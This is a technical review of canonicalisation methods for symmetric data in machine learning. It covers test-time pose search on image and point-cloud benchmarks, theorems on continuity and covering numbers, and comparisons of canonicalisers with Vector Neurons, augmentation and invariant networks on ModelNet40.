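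On the TU Berlin sketch dataset, weighted coordinate descent is the most accurate search, at 28.7 per cent, even though its score gap of 0.69 is the largest.

One possible explanation is that an energy can have narrow dips at wrong poses as well as a broad valley around the right one. Random samples are more likely to land in the broad valley. Refinement then finds a lower point within it, which would explain why refinement improves both the score and the accuracy. A more systematic search might find the narrow dips more often. Lindner and colleagues mapped the energies of one EMNIST letter and found many local minima, even when they varied only two of the five parameters.

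The range of the search matters for a similar reason. With the logit energy on MNIST, a search limited to mild scaling and shear was more accurate than one whose range included the exact inverse of every transformation in the test set. The wider range includes more wrong transformations with low energies, even though it also includes the right one more often.

Coordinate descent can beat random search when the budget is fewer than about 30 evaluations. With 60 evaluations, a search using the logit energy takes about 0.9 milliseconds per digit and 36 milliseconds per point cloud on a desktop graphics card.

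### How close the search comes to retraining

Lindner and colleagues combined random search, refinement and the best distance for each dataset, and compared this approach with methods that require training. Each table cell shows percentage accuracy on the original test set, then on the transformed one. The ModelNet10 point clouds are only rotated, while the other datasets are also scaled and sheared.

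| Dataset | Test-time search | Search with a learned energy | Augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1 / 89.8 | 98.6 / 98.1 | 99.2 / 98.7 |
| EMNIST | 64.4 / 56.1 | 76.7 / 75.6 | 83.2 / 82.1 |
| TU Berlin | 34.0 / 28.1 | 35.0 / 31.2 | 42.4 / 40.7 |
| ModelNet10 | 60.6 / 59.6 | 70.1 / 68.2 | 80.1 / 83.9 |

On all four transformed test sets, test-time search was the most accurate of the methods that need no training. Augmented training was more accurate on all four, by 26 points on transformed EMNIST. Equivariant networks were more accurate still on EMNIST (84.1 and 83.9 per cent) and ModelNet10 (87.8 per cent on both test sets).

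The augmented classifier labels 82 per cent of the transformed letters correctly, so they remain recognisable. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from canonicalisation, and the learned energy helps to show where. Lindner and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether the classifier would label a given version of an image correctly, which is a more direct target than how typical the image looks. With the same classifier as in the first column, accuracy on transformed EMNIST rises from 56.1 to 75.6 per cent. Not all of this gain comes from the score, because the learned energy's network is smaller and needs less compute, which also allows a larger search.

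Part of the problem may be that the classifier's features discard information about pose. When Lindner and colleagues trained energies on features from different layers, the energies based on deeper layers did worse on EMNIST.

On ModelNet10, the canonicalisation appears to be consistent but wrong. Accuracy is almost the same on the original and rotated objects, as the equal-error result predicts for an exact canonicaliser, but it is 27 to 28 points lower than the equivariant network's. On the image datasets, accuracy is five to eight points lower on the transformed test set than on the original, so the search does not reliably bring the two versions of an image to the same form.

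The search has some advantages in these comparisons. It uses the same kinds of transformation that created the test set, over the same ranges, which a user would have to guess in practice. Lindner and colleagues also tuned the scores on transformed validation images.

The method does better on SI-Score, a set of ImageNet objects cut out, rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds. Rotation is the only transformation, so Lindner and colleagues tried 17 evenly spaced angles for each image. ResNet50 alone classified 48.0 per cent of the images correctly. Choosing the angle by a per-class nearest-neighbour distance raised this to 60.7 per cent, while choosing it by logit energy gave only 48.3. Both searches tried all 17 angles, so only the score explains the difference. Averaging predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9 per cent.

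For a vision transformer on the same images, ITS raised accuracy from 38.8 to 49.0 per cent, and averaging over rotations raised it to 49.5. A search with a weak score may therefore do no better than averaging.

### Leaving aligned inputs alone

A canonicaliser that processes every input can damage those that are already upright. The search may choose the wrong pose, and even a small unnecessary change distorts the features that the classifier uses. FoCal lowered ResNet50's accuracy on upright ImageNet photographs from 75.2 to 66.3 per cent.

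Whether the gain on rotated inputs outweighs this loss depends on how common such inputs are. For ResNet50, FoCal lowers accuracy by 8.9 points on upright photographs and raises it by 13.4 on randomly rotated ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if at least 40 per cent of the photographs are randomly rotated. For CLIP, which loses less, the threshold is 22 per cent. Most collections of photographs contain a far smaller share of rotated images.

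Lindner and colleagues reduce the damage with two gates, both based on the same out-of-distribution score S:

- The *selection gate* decides whether to search at all. If S(x) is at or below a threshold τ, the input goes straight to the classifier.
- The *acceptance gate* checks the result of the search. It keeps the transformed version only if its score is lower than S(x), and otherwise returns the original.

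With a threshold of 0.3, for example, an upright digit that scores 0.2 skips the search, while a rotated digit that scores 0.6 triggers it. If the best version found scores 0.25, the classifier receives that version. If the best version scores 0.7, the classifier receives the original digit.

The threshold τ trades accuracy on transformed inputs against accuracy on aligned ones. A very low τ sends every input to the search, which gives the highest accuracy on transformed inputs but lowers accuracy on aligned ones the most. A very high τ switches canonicalisation off. In between, some transformed inputs score low enough to skip the search, so accuracy on transformed inputs is lower than when canonicalising every input. Skipping the search also saves computing time. Lindner and colleagues choose τ on a validation set that contains transformed images.

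On EMNIST and ModelNet10, an intermediate threshold keeps most of the accuracy on original inputs and considerably improves accuracy on transformed ones. The trade-off on MNIST is similarly good. On TU Berlin, accuracy gains on transformed sketches come with comparable losses on original ones. Requiring the new score to be lower by at least a tenth of the range of scores on the validation set improves the trade-off there, but reduces the highest accuracy the method can reach on transformed sketches.

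Singhal and colleagues tried a simpler check for photographs, comparing the energy of the image with its energy after a quarter turn in each direction. This distinguished upright from rotated images with 95 per cent accuracy. If such a check made mistakes equally often on easy and hard photographs, ResNet50 with FoCal would score about 75 per cent on upright ImageNet photographs and 63 per cent on rotated ones. That would recover almost all the accuracy FoCal loses on upright photographs, while lowering accuracy on rotated ones by less than one point.

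The gates cannot correct a misleading score, because they use the same score. An upside-down 6 that looks like a typical 9 passes the selection gate and reaches the classifier unchanged. The tests may also make gating look easier than it is. The objects in SI-Score appear on unusual backgrounds, which raise the out-of-distribution score regardless of rotation. No dataset in the study has a realistic mixture of aligned and transformed inputs.

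A gate can also choose between two classifiers instead of deciding whether to search. On EMNIST, Lindner and colleagues sent familiar-looking inputs to the ordinary classifier and the rest to one trained with augmentation. This gave a better trade-off than gated canonicalisation, even when the latter used the learned energy. Test-time search is therefore most useful when nobody can train a second model, or when the transformations become known only after training.

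## Point clouds: how the choice of canonical form affects learning

A test-time search looks for the canonical form that suits an existing classifier. If we instead train a new predictor on canonical forms, any consistent rule for choosing them makes the combined model exactly invariant, but some rules leave the predictor with much more to learn than others. For example, a computer stores a cloud of n points as a list, and the points can be listed in n! = 1 × 2 × … × n different orders. A multilayer perceptron reads the coordinates in the order they arrive, so it treats these lists as different inputs unless a canonicaliser puts the points into a standard order.

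### Small movements that cause large jumps

The simplest rule sorts the points by their first coordinate and uses the second to break ties. For the points (0.50, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.9), the sorted list is

(0.50, 0.1), (0.51, 0.9)

If the left-hand point moves right by 0.02, the list becomes

(0.51, 0.9), (0.52, 0.1)

The cloud has hardly changed, but the second number in the list has jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 and the fourth from 0.9 to 0.1. Training a perceptron on lists like the original does not ensure that it will give a similar output for the new one. Sorting numbers on a line never causes such a jump, because two numbers are equal at the moment they swap places.

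Rotations have a similar problem. A common rule rotates the cloud so that its longest direction is horizontal. This direction is the first of the cloud's *principal axes*, the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, ordered by how widely the points spread along them. Suppose the points lie on an ellipse with a small notch at its right-hand end. While the ellipse is slightly wider than tall, the rule does not rotate it, and the notch stays on the horizontal axis. If the ellipse narrows, passes through a circle and becomes slightly taller than wide, the rule rotates it by 90 degrees and the notch moves to the vertical axis.

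The principal axes also have arbitrary signs, since −v is an eigenvector whenever v is. In three dimensions this leaves eight combinations of signs, or four if the group excludes reflections. We can choose each sign so that the skewness along that axis is positive, which roughly means the longer tail of points lies on the positive side. But when the cloud is almost symmetric along an axis, a tiny movement can still flip the sign. Frame averaging over principal axes instead runs the model on all sign combinations and averages the results. This removes the jumps caused by the signs, but not the jump at the circle, where the axes swap.

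### Groups with no continuous canonicaliser

A cleverer rule cannot always avoid the jumps. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no continuous canonicalisation exists for n points in d dimensions in the following cases:

- The group reorders the points, and n and d are both at least 2.
- The group rotates points that have a fixed order, d is at least 2, and n is at least d.
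- The group rotates and reflects points that have a fixed order, and n is greater than d.

The conditions for rotations and reflections are sharp, because a continuous rule exists for any smaller number of points. Translations also have a continuous rule, which moves the first point to the origin. The paper leaves open whether a continuous rule exists for rotations of unordered clouds.

The idea behind the proof for reordering can be shown with two points in the plane and a continuous rule that puts one of them first. As long as the points stay apart, the same one must remain first, because a change of order would be a jump. If the points move around each other without meeting until they have swapped places, the cloud is the same as at the start, so the rule must return the same list. But the point that began first must still be first, and it is now in the other's original position, so the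 list must also be different. The argument fails on a line, because two points cannot swap without meeting.

The signs of principal axes have the same problem. If a roughly round cloud is stretched slightly in one direction, and that direction is then turned gradually through 180 degrees while everything else stays in place, the cloud returns to its initial stretched shape. But an arrow that follows the long axis throughout the turn ends up pointing the opposite way. Any rule for choosing the sign must therefore jump at some point during the turn.

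For rotations in general, Dym and colleagues start with two ordered points in the plane, scaled so that the squares of their distances from the origin add up to 1. The four coordinates then lie on a three-dimensional sphere. Ignoring rotations leaves only the ratio of the two distances and the angle between the points. These act like latitude and longitude, so the orbits form an ordinary sphere. A continuous canonicaliser would place a copy of this ordinary sphere inside the three-dimensional one, with one point for each orbit. But any such copy can shrink smoothly to a point inside the larger sphere. Mapping every stage of the shrinking back to orbits would shrink the ordinary sphere to a point within its own surface, which is impossible, so no continuous canonicaliser exists in this case. They state this argument using homology groups and extend it to higher dimensions by induction.

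Dym and colleagues show that for any discontinuous canonicaliser, some continuous predictor makes the combined model discontinuous. Not every predictor does, since one that is already invariant cancels the jump. They also looked for jumps in a trained model, using published code for the learned canonicaliser of Kaba and colleagues. That canonicaliser builds its rotation with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which is unstable when its input vectors are almost parallel, as they are when all the points lie close to one line through the origin. Near such a cloud, two slightly different inputs gave rotations that differed by 111 per cent on average, relative to the size of the rotation matrix, compared with 0.002 per cent near a random cloud. The complete model's outputs differed by only 4.1 per cent near the first cloud and 0.09 per cent near the random one, so the predictor removed most of the jump.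 The practical damage is also limited because few real objects look like a straight line.

### Weighted frames

Ordinary frame averaging, which weights every member of the frame equally, cannot restore continuity with a small frame. For reordering, Dym and colleagues prove that a frame preserves continuity only if it contains all n! orders, which is full group averaging. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite frame is enough.

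They therefore propose *weighted frames*, which give each transformation gᵢ a weight that depends on the input:

φ(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) f(gᵢ(x)⁻¹ · x)

The weights add up to 1, and each transformation's weight falls to zero before the transformation jumps. For rotations in the plane, undoing gᵢ rotates point i onto the positive horizontal axis, and the weight of gᵢ depends on the point's distance from the origin. If the point passes through the origin, its direction changes abruptly, but gᵢ has zero weight at that moment.

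For unordered points, the method sorts the cloud along several directions and weights each direction in proportion to the smallest gap between any two points along it. In the example above, the gap is 0.01 along the first coordinate and 0.8 along the second, so the weights are about 0.012 and 0.988. As the left-hand point moves right, the weight of the first coordinate drops to zero when the two points have the same first coordinate, then rises again with the order reversed. Almost all the weight stays on the second coordinate, where the order never changes, and the output varies smoothly.

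If no two points coincide, (n − 1)d directions are enough. For ten points in the plane, the predictor runs 18 times instead of 3,628,800. If points can coincide, the method needs more orders, up to roughly n^(2(d−1)). It then weights each order by the probability that sorting along a random direction produces it, and in practice draws only a few directions at random. At symmetric inputs, these frames satisfy only a version of relaxed equivariance. That is enough for class labels, but outputs with a direction need extra conditions on the predictor.

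Dym and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, each converted into a cloud of 100 points in random order. A perceptron classified 25.5 per cent of the test clouds correctly without ordering and 85.6 per cent with the points sorted by horizontal coordinate. The weighted frame with random directions reached 74.2 per cent with one direction per test cloud, 85.9 with five and 88.7 with 25. Sampling a few random orders from the full group gave at most 22.6 per cent, because a few samples cover almost none of the 100! possible orders.

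The best weighted frame beats sorting by three percentage points but requires running the predictor 25 times. Continuity may not explain the whole gain, because the perceptron also saw each cloud in several orders during training, which works like data augmentation. Averaging 25 predictions also often improves accuracy by itself.

### Letting the classifier choose the form

A different way to restore continuity is to let the canonical form depend on the predictor as well as the input. Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, do this for classification. Their network gives each class j a score f_j. For every class separately, the method finds the transformation that makes that score as high as possible:

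F_j(x) = max f_j(g⁻¹ · x), taken over all g

The predicted class is the one with the highest maximum. This is like turning a picture around to see whether it could show a horse, then doing the same for a cat and a dog.

F_j is invariant because every input on an orbit produces the same set of scores, and so the same maximum. It is also continuous when the group consists of rotations. If the input moves slightly, the score of each rotated copy changes by less than some small amount ε, so the highest score does too, even if a different rotation now achieves it. Suppose two rotations of a nearly round object score 0.80 and 0.79, and a small movement reverses these numbers. The chosen rotation changes abruptly, but the maximum is still 0.80. Lin and Levie also prove that the method can approximate every continuous invariant function if the underlying network can approximate every continuous function.

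The method resembles the test-time searches that use a classifier's own logits, except that it also searches during training. If a chair on its side scores highly as a table, the training loss rises, so the network learns to give that pose a lower table score. A classifier trained only on upright objects never gets this correction.

Lin and Levie put one wave on each half of a grid and tested whether models could tell if the two waves ran in the same direction. Nine other methods, including frame averaging, scored 50 per cent, the chance level, while adaptive canonicalisation scored 99.4 per cent. Many of the other methods treat all directions alike at every step, so they lose the difference between the two waves. On ModelNet40, PointNet scored 81.1 per cent with adaptive canonicalisation and 79.7 per cent with the canonicaliser of Kaba and colleagues, a difference about the size of the variation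 between runs. Both the training and test objects were randomly rotated, so this comparison does not measure a symmetry shift.

In practice, the method tries a finite sample of transformations and improves the best one by gradient descent. The guarantees hold only to the extent that this search finds the true maximum. The method also needs a separate search for each class, or 40 searches per object on ModelNet40. The theory does not cover regression.

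### Counting what remains to learn

Sverdlov and colleagues use *covering numbers* to measure how much harder one canonical form makes learning than another, which continuity does not measure. The covering number of a set at tolerance r is the smallest number of reference inputs needed for every member of the set to lie within distance r of at least one of them. If the covering number is large, the training data must cover many different cases.

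The covering number N appears in a bound on the *generalisation error*, the difference between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. With m training examples, the difference is at most

2Lr + M √((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here L limits how quickly the loss can change as the input moves, and M is the largest possible loss. A smaller tolerance r reduces the first part but increases N.

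Which set N refers to depends on how the model handles the symmetry. An ordinary network has to deal with the full space of inputs, and a canonicalised one only with the canonical slice. For an invariant or group-averaged model, the relevant set is the *quotient space*, in which each orbit counts as a single point and the distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between their members. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that

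N(quotient space) ≤ N(canonical slice) ≤ N(full space)

The right-hand inequality holds because the slice is part of the full space, so any set of reference inputs that covers the full space also covers the slice. The left-hand one holds because two orbits are never further apart than their canonical forms. For a finite group, the largest of the three numbers is at most the smallest multiplied by the number of transformations in the group. The choice of canonical form can therefore make only a small difference for a group of four rotations, but a large one for the n! reorderings of a cloud.

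A good canonical form keeps similar orbits close together on the slice. For example, consider a group that acts on the number line by changing the sign of a number. The rule that returns |t| reaches the lower limit at every tolerance. Another valid rule returns |t| if |t| is greater than 1/2 and −|t| otherwise, so it sends 0.51 to 0.51 but 0.49 to −0.49. If all the data lie near 1/2 and −1/2, this second rule gives no benefit because the canonical forms still lie near both points.

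Sverdlov and colleagues show that a canonicaliser reaches the lower limit at every tolerance if it never moves two inputs further apart. Sorting numbers on a line and centring a cloud both have this property. A discontinuous canonicaliser cannot have it, so the theorem of Dym and colleagues rules out the property for reordering in two or more dimensions.

### Sorting compared with the quotient

Points in the unit square show how large the difference can become. Let the distance between two lists of points be the largest difference in any coordinate, and set the tolerance to 1/4. The unit square splits into four equal squares, and the centre of each is within the tolerance of every point in it.

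In an arbitrarily ordered list of n points, each point can lie in any of four quarters, which gives 4ⁿ cases. In the quotient space, only the number of points in each quarter matters. For ten points, this reduces the number of cases from 4¹⁰, about a million, to 286.

Sorting by the first coordinate should ideally bring the number of cases close to 286, but it fails when the first coordinates are almost equal, such as 0.5001, 0.5002 and 0.5003. Each second coordinate in the sorted list can then be in the upper or lower half of the square, which gives 2ⁿ cases. The first coordinates can all be in the left half or all in the right half, so there are at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ cases in total.

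| Set | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Full space (exact) | 1,048,576 | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| Slice from sorting (at least) | 2,048 | 2,097,152 |
| Quotient space (at most) | 286 | 1,771 |

With 10,000 training examples and 20 points, the square-root part of the bound is about 0.5M for the quotient space (ignoring the small term with δ) and at least 17M for sorting. The loss never exceeds M, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for sorted lists at this tolerance. The predictor may still do well, because the bound covers the worst case and real clouds rarely contain points with almost equal first coordinates.

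### Ordering points along a Hilbert curve

Point Transformer V3, a leading network for point clouds, orders points along space-filling curves such as the Hilbert curve. In a square, this curve visits the four quarters in the order bottom left, top left, top right, bottom right. Within each quarter, it visits four smaller squares in a similar pattern, rotated or reflected where necessary so that consecutive squares always share a side. Repeating this subdivision several times produces a path through a fine grid, and the canonicaliser lists the points in the order the path reaches their squares.

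Places that are close together along the path are also close together in the square. In d dimensions, two places separated by a fraction s of the path's length are at most 4s^(1/d) apart. Two points that are nearly tied in the Hilbert order are therefore near each other, so swapping them barely changes the list. Sorting by first coordinate doesn't guarantee this, because two points with almost equal first coordinates may be at opposite ends of the square.

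The same property explains how the covering number grows. We can cut the path into q pieces, each contained in a region small enough for the tolerance. The number of points in each piece then determines the ordered list, up to the tolerance. There are C(n + q − 1, n) ways to distribute n points among q pieces, which grows like n^(q−1). Since q does not depend on n, this growth is polynomial, whereas the lower bound for sorting doubles with each additional point.

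The result gives a useful estimate only for large clouds. At a tolerance of 1/4 in two dimensions, the proof uses about 129 pieces, so its upper bound is a polynomial of degree about 128. For 10 or 20 points, this bound is far larger than the covering number of the full space, and it drops below the lower bound for sorting only at about 430 points.

Hilbert ordering is not continuous either. A point that crosses the middle of the bottom edge moves from the first quarter of the path to the last, and so from near the start of the list to near its end. Every point in between shifts by one place. The new list still follows the path, though, so the jump does not add the huge number of cases that sorting produces.

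### Accuracy on ordinary test data

Sverdlov and colleagues used a simple perceptron to compare the orderings on ModelNet40. They also trained DeepSets, which processes each point separately and combines the results in a way that ignores order. The distance in the table is the average distance from a test cloud to the nearest training cloud of the same class, measured after ordering or, for DeepSets, in the quotient space. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and the last column comes from a separate run with an eighth of the training data.

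| Method | Distance to nearest training cloud | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Test accuracy, 1,230 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering | 0.382 | 44.1 | 55.9 | 30.7 |
| Sorting | 0.299 | 69.2 | 25.6 | 50.4 |
| Hilbert curve | 0.195 | 74.2 | 8.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSets | 0.096 | 75.5 | 3.9 | 64.4 |

The ranking is the same in every column. Without an ordering, the perceptron classified every training cloud correctly but fewer than half of the test clouds, so it had largely memorised the training data. Hilbert ordering improved on sorting by five percentage points with the full training set and by almost ten with the small one. One would expect a larger gain with less data if a better canonical form reduces how much data the predictor needs. The comparison with DeepSets is harder to interpret because DeepSets is also a different kind of network. All four accuracies are far below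 those of the best point-cloud networks.

A second experiment on ModelNet40 compared ways of dealing with the ambiguous signs of the principal axes, which determined the orientation of each object. DeepSets handled the order of the points. Averaging over all eight sign combinations gave 76.0 per cent accuracy. Choosing the signs by skewness and training with random signs both gave 74.2, and ignoring the ambiguity gave 72.9. Averaging needs eight runs for a gain of 1.8 points over the skewness rule.

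On handwritten digits rotated by quarter turns, averaging over all four rotations in the group gave 97.3 per cent accuracy. The learned canonicaliser of Kaba and colleagues reached 96.5 per cent, the same canonicaliser with untrained weights 95.5, and a plain convolutional network 94.7. These small differences are consistent with the result that a group of four elements can change the covering number by at most a factor of four.

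The choice of method matters much more when the task is to recognise a digit from the weights of a small network that encodes its image. Swapping hidden neurons in such a network changes the order of the weights but not the image. Canonicalisation raised a perceptron's score from 16.3 to 31.1 per cent, but a network built to be invariant scored 86.7 per cent. On a large set of molecules, there was no statistically significant difference between canonicalising the signs of graph eigenvectors and flipping them at random during training.

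These experiments measure ordinary generalisation rather than generalisation under a symmetry shift, because the training and test data have the same distribution of orders and orientations. They do show what accuracy an exact method would keep under such a shift. If the points in each test cloud came in a completely new order, sorting, Hilbert ordering and DeepSets would return the same answers, so their accuracies would remain 69.2, 74.2 and 75.5 per cent. The covering number affects the predictor's error on the slice, and the equal-error result extends that error to the whole orbit.

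Models that are not exactly invariant have no such guarantee. Training with random signs only encourages the network to give the same answer for every combination of signs. If the method does not handle the sign ambiguity, the software that computes the axes may return different signs for a rotated copy. Discontinuities become a risk when the shift also includes noise or missing points, because a small disturbance near a discontinuity can give the predictor a very different list.

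### When canonicalisation can beat averaging

The bounds in *Generalization Bounds for Canonicalization* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2025) favour group averaging when data are scarce, but can favour canonicalisation when there are enough examples. The ordering of covering numbers, by contrast, suggests that group averaging should always do at least as well as canonicalisation if the computation is feasible.

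The reason is that canonicalisation can represent more functions. Suppose the predictor is a linear function of three numbers, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, and the answer must not depend on their order. Averaging over all six orders gives each number the same coefficient, so the model can only return a multiple of the sum. If a canonicaliser first sorts the numbers, the predictor can return the minimum by giving the smallest number a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. It can still return the sum by using equal coefficients. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that if the set of possible predictors is closed under addition, scaling and the group's transformations, canonicalisation can represent everything that group averaging can, and sometimes more.

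The extra freedom increases the error from noisy labels, because the model has more coefficients to estimate. As a rough example, suppose the three numbers are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, each model also has a constant term, and the label noise has variance 1. With m examples, the noise adds about p/m to the expected squared error of a least-squares fit with p coefficients, which is 2/m for averaging and 4/m for canonicalisation. If the target is the sum, averaging is better for any m. If the target is the minimum, the best averaging model, a multiple of the sum plus a constant, has an error of 0.06 however large m is. Averaging is then better with fewer than about 33 examples, and canonicalisation is better with more.

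Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove a more general version for polynomials of degree at most k, with data distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions and a finite group G of rotations or reflections. Up to constant factors, their bounds on the squared error are

canonicalisation: Dσ²/m + k^(−2β)

group averaging: Dσ²/(|G| m) + k^(−2s)

Here D is the number of coefficients in the polynomial, σ² is the variance of the noise, and s describes how smooth the target is. The number β describes the target's *alignment* with the canonicaliser, meaning how quickly the canonicalised polynomials approach the target as k increases. It is always at least s. If β is larger than s, canonicalisation has the smaller bound once m is well above a critical number of examples, which grows like σ²k^(2s+d−1). If β equals s, canonicalisation never gains this advantage.

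An experiment with cubic polynomials in three variables and 100 training examples fits this explanation. The target was a mixture of a linear function and a function built from the maximum and minimum of the variables. Canonicalisation by sorting did better as the second function's weight in the mixture increased.

These results are compatible with the ordering proved by Sverdlov and colleagues because the two analyses concern different errors. The covering number bounds the gap between training and test performance, whereas Tahmasebi and Jegelka bound the total error, which also depends on how closely the model can fit the target. A canonicalised model can have a larger gap but a lower total error if it fits the target much better. Sverdlov and colleagues draw the same distinction, and acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight and that the constant L can differ between methods.

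The ModelNet40 results show both effects to some extent. The perceptron with sorted points reached 94.8 per cent accuracy on its training data, compared with 79.4 per cent for DeepSets, an invariant network, but its accuracy dropped so much more on test data that it finished below DeepSets. The lead of DeepSets over canonicalisation by Hilbert ordering shrank from 4.3 percentage points with 1,230 training examples to 1.1 with the full training set.

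### Generating samples on the slice

Canonicalisation can also make a generative model easier to train. *Flow matching* trains a network to transform noise into data by predicting the direction from a noise sample to a data sample, given a point between them. Suppose the data are the numbers 1 and −1, equally likely, and the network receives the midpoint 0. This point may lie on a path from −1 to 1 or on one from 1 to −1, so the best prediction is the average of the two directions, which is zero and wrong in both cases. If canonicalisation maps all the data to 1, only one direction remains. *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization* proves that, for suitably matched pairs of noise and data, the unavoidable training error splits into a part that remains on the slice and a part caused by the symmetry, which canonicalisation removes. Randomly transforming the generated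 samples then restores the full distribution, provided that almost no input is itself symmetric and that centring has removed translations. The paper's method canonicalises the order of a molecule's atoms and its orientation, and it produced a higher share of stable and valid molecules than earlier methods on GEOM-DRUG, a dataset of drug-like molecules.

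## Rotated 3D objects and scenes: comparison with equivariant networks and augmentation

For 3D data, the main alternatives to canonicalisation are networks with equivariant layers and ordinary networks trained on rotated copies of the training data. ModelNet40 is the most common benchmark for all three approaches. In its hardest setting, training objects are rotated only about the vertical axis, while test objects are rotated about any axis.

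### ModelNet40 under arbitrary rotations

Mondal and colleagues compared the methods in 2023 with two networks as the starting point. PointNet processes each point separately and then pools the results, while DGCNN also compares each point with its nearest neighbours. *Vector Neurons*, which Congyue Deng and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a way of rebuilding such networks from equivariant layers. On objects rotated only about the vertical axis, PointNet scores 85.9 per cent and DGCNN 90.3. The table gives accuracy on arbitrarily rotated objects:

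| Method | Trained without arbitrary rotations (%) | Trained with arbitrary rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 19.6 | 74.7 |
| PointNet with Vector Neurons | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| PointNet with the canonicaliser of Kaba and colleagues | 79.6 | 79.7 |
| PointNet with a prior-regularised canonicaliser | 84.3 | – |
| DGCNN | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| DGCNN with Vector Neurons | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| DGCNN with the canonicaliser of Kaba and colleagues | 88.8 | 90.0 |
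| DGCNN with a prior-regularised canonicaliser | 90.2 | – |

The canonicalisation prior from the section on photographs trains the prior-regularised canonicaliser to leave aligned objects unchanged. Mondal and colleagues trained the canonicaliser without rotations and started from pretrained predictors.

For DGCNN, the choice of method makes little difference. The canonicaliser scores 90.2 per cent, Vector Neurons 89.5 and augmentation 88.6. The canonicaliser's score varies by 1.3 points between runs, so it is level with Vector Neurons.

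The differences are larger for PointNet. Learning all orientations lowers its accuracy by 11 points, from 85.9 to 74.7 per cent, compared with less than two points for DGCNN. Mondal and colleagues give this as the reason the prior, which limits the unwanted augmentation during training, helps PointNet more. Rebuilding PointNet with Vector Neurons also lowers its accuracy. The rebuilt network is invariant, so it should score about 77.5 per cent on upright objects too, eight points below the original.

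The same methods can label the parts of an object, such as the legs of a chair. On arbitrarily rotated objects from the ShapeNet dataset, the overlap between predicted and true parts is 49.3 per cent for plain DGCNN, 78.6 with augmentation, 81.4 with Vector Neurons and 84.3 with the prior-regularised canonicaliser.

ModelNet40 suits the prior because its objects already share a standard orientation. Small differences in comparison tables deserve little weight, since researchers often reprint old results instead of retraining every network. Lin and Levie, for example, took their figures for PointNet, DGCNN and both Vector Neuron networks from earlier papers.

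### How Vector Neurons preserve rotations

A vector neuron holds a 3D vector instead of an ordinary neuron's single number, and every layer has to rotate its output vectors whenever its input vectors rotate.

The linear layers do this by adding arrows together in learned proportions. Suppose one output is 2v₁ − 0.5v₂. If a rotation R turns the whole object, the layer computes

2Rv₁ − 0.5Rv₂ = R(2v₁ − 0.5v₂)

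which is the old output, rotated. The weights multiply whole arrows, so the x-coordinate never mixes with the y-coordinate. The layer also has no constant term, because a fixed arrow would not turn with the object.

ReLU needs a replacement, since it treats the coordinate axes as special. For each arrow q, a second linear layer computes a direction k. If q · k is zero or positive, q passes through unchanged. If it is negative, the layer removes the part of q that lies along k:

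q − (q · k / ‖k‖²) k

If q = (1, −2) and k = (0, 1), their dot product is −2, so the layer removes the vertical part of q and returns (1, 0). A quarter turn changes q to (2, 1) and k to (−1, 0). Their dot product is still −2, and the layer now returns (0, 1), which is the original output after the same quarter turn.

A class label must not change when the object rotates, so the last part of the network takes dot products between the arrows and a few learned directions. These dot products stay the same when the arrows and directions rotate together. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that expressing an arrow in a canonical frame also means taking its dot products with the axes of that frame. Vector Neurons therefore perform something like canonicalisation near the end of the network, whereas a canonicaliser does it before the first layer.

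This symmetry holds for every choice of weights, so training cannot break it. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tested this with three optimisers. The equivariance error after training was at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ for each, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary network.

The restriction limits what the complete network can compute. Its linear layers are as general as rotation equivariance allows, because in three dimensions multiplying by a number is the only linear operation on a single vector that commutes with every rotation. But doubling all the input vectors doubles the network's output vectors, so it cannot compute the cross product of two vectors, which would become four times as large.

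### Rotation robustness and noise

The ModelNet40 settings are still in use. *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (2025) tests a new invariant network with them, and *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) calls them the standard protocol. But these settings only test how well networks handle rotation on clean computer models, while real scanners also add noise and miss the far side of an object.

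*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) tested ten networks on five datasets, three of them from real scans. It measured how far a network's internal description of an object drifts when a disturbance grows from moderate to severe, where zero means no extra drift. The table shows five of the networks on a ten-class subset of ModelNet40. RIConv++ is an invariant network that describes each point by distances and angles relative to its neighbours. The last column gives the average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption from a separate benchmark, ModelNet40-C.

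| Network | Drift under rotation | Drift under noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.259 | 0.143 | 89.9 | 66.3 |
| DGCNN | 0.169 | 0.105 | 93.4 | 80.6 |
| PointNet with Vector Neurons | about 0 | 0.332 | 87.7 | 60.1 |
| DGCNN with Vector Neurons | about 0 | 0.154 | 87.4 | 64.6 |
| RIConv++ | about 0 | 0.537 | 90.1 | 77.5 |

Vector Neurons remove the drift under rotation but increase the drift under noise, and they lower the accuracy of DGCNN on corrupted objects by 16 points. Chowdhury and colleagues found the same weakness to noise when they canonicalised objects by their principal axes. Noise moves the points that determine the axes, so the whole object turns slightly. The trade-off does not always hold, because PointNet++, an ordinary network, has a drift of 0.454 under noise.

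Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained every network on rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies of the objects, with an extra loss that penalised differences between a network's representations of each copy and the original. The best ordinary network, PointMLP, and the best invariant one, RIConv++, both scored 82.3 per cent on corrupted objects. On the rotation corruption alone, RIConv++ still led slightly, by 90.0 to 88.5 per cent.

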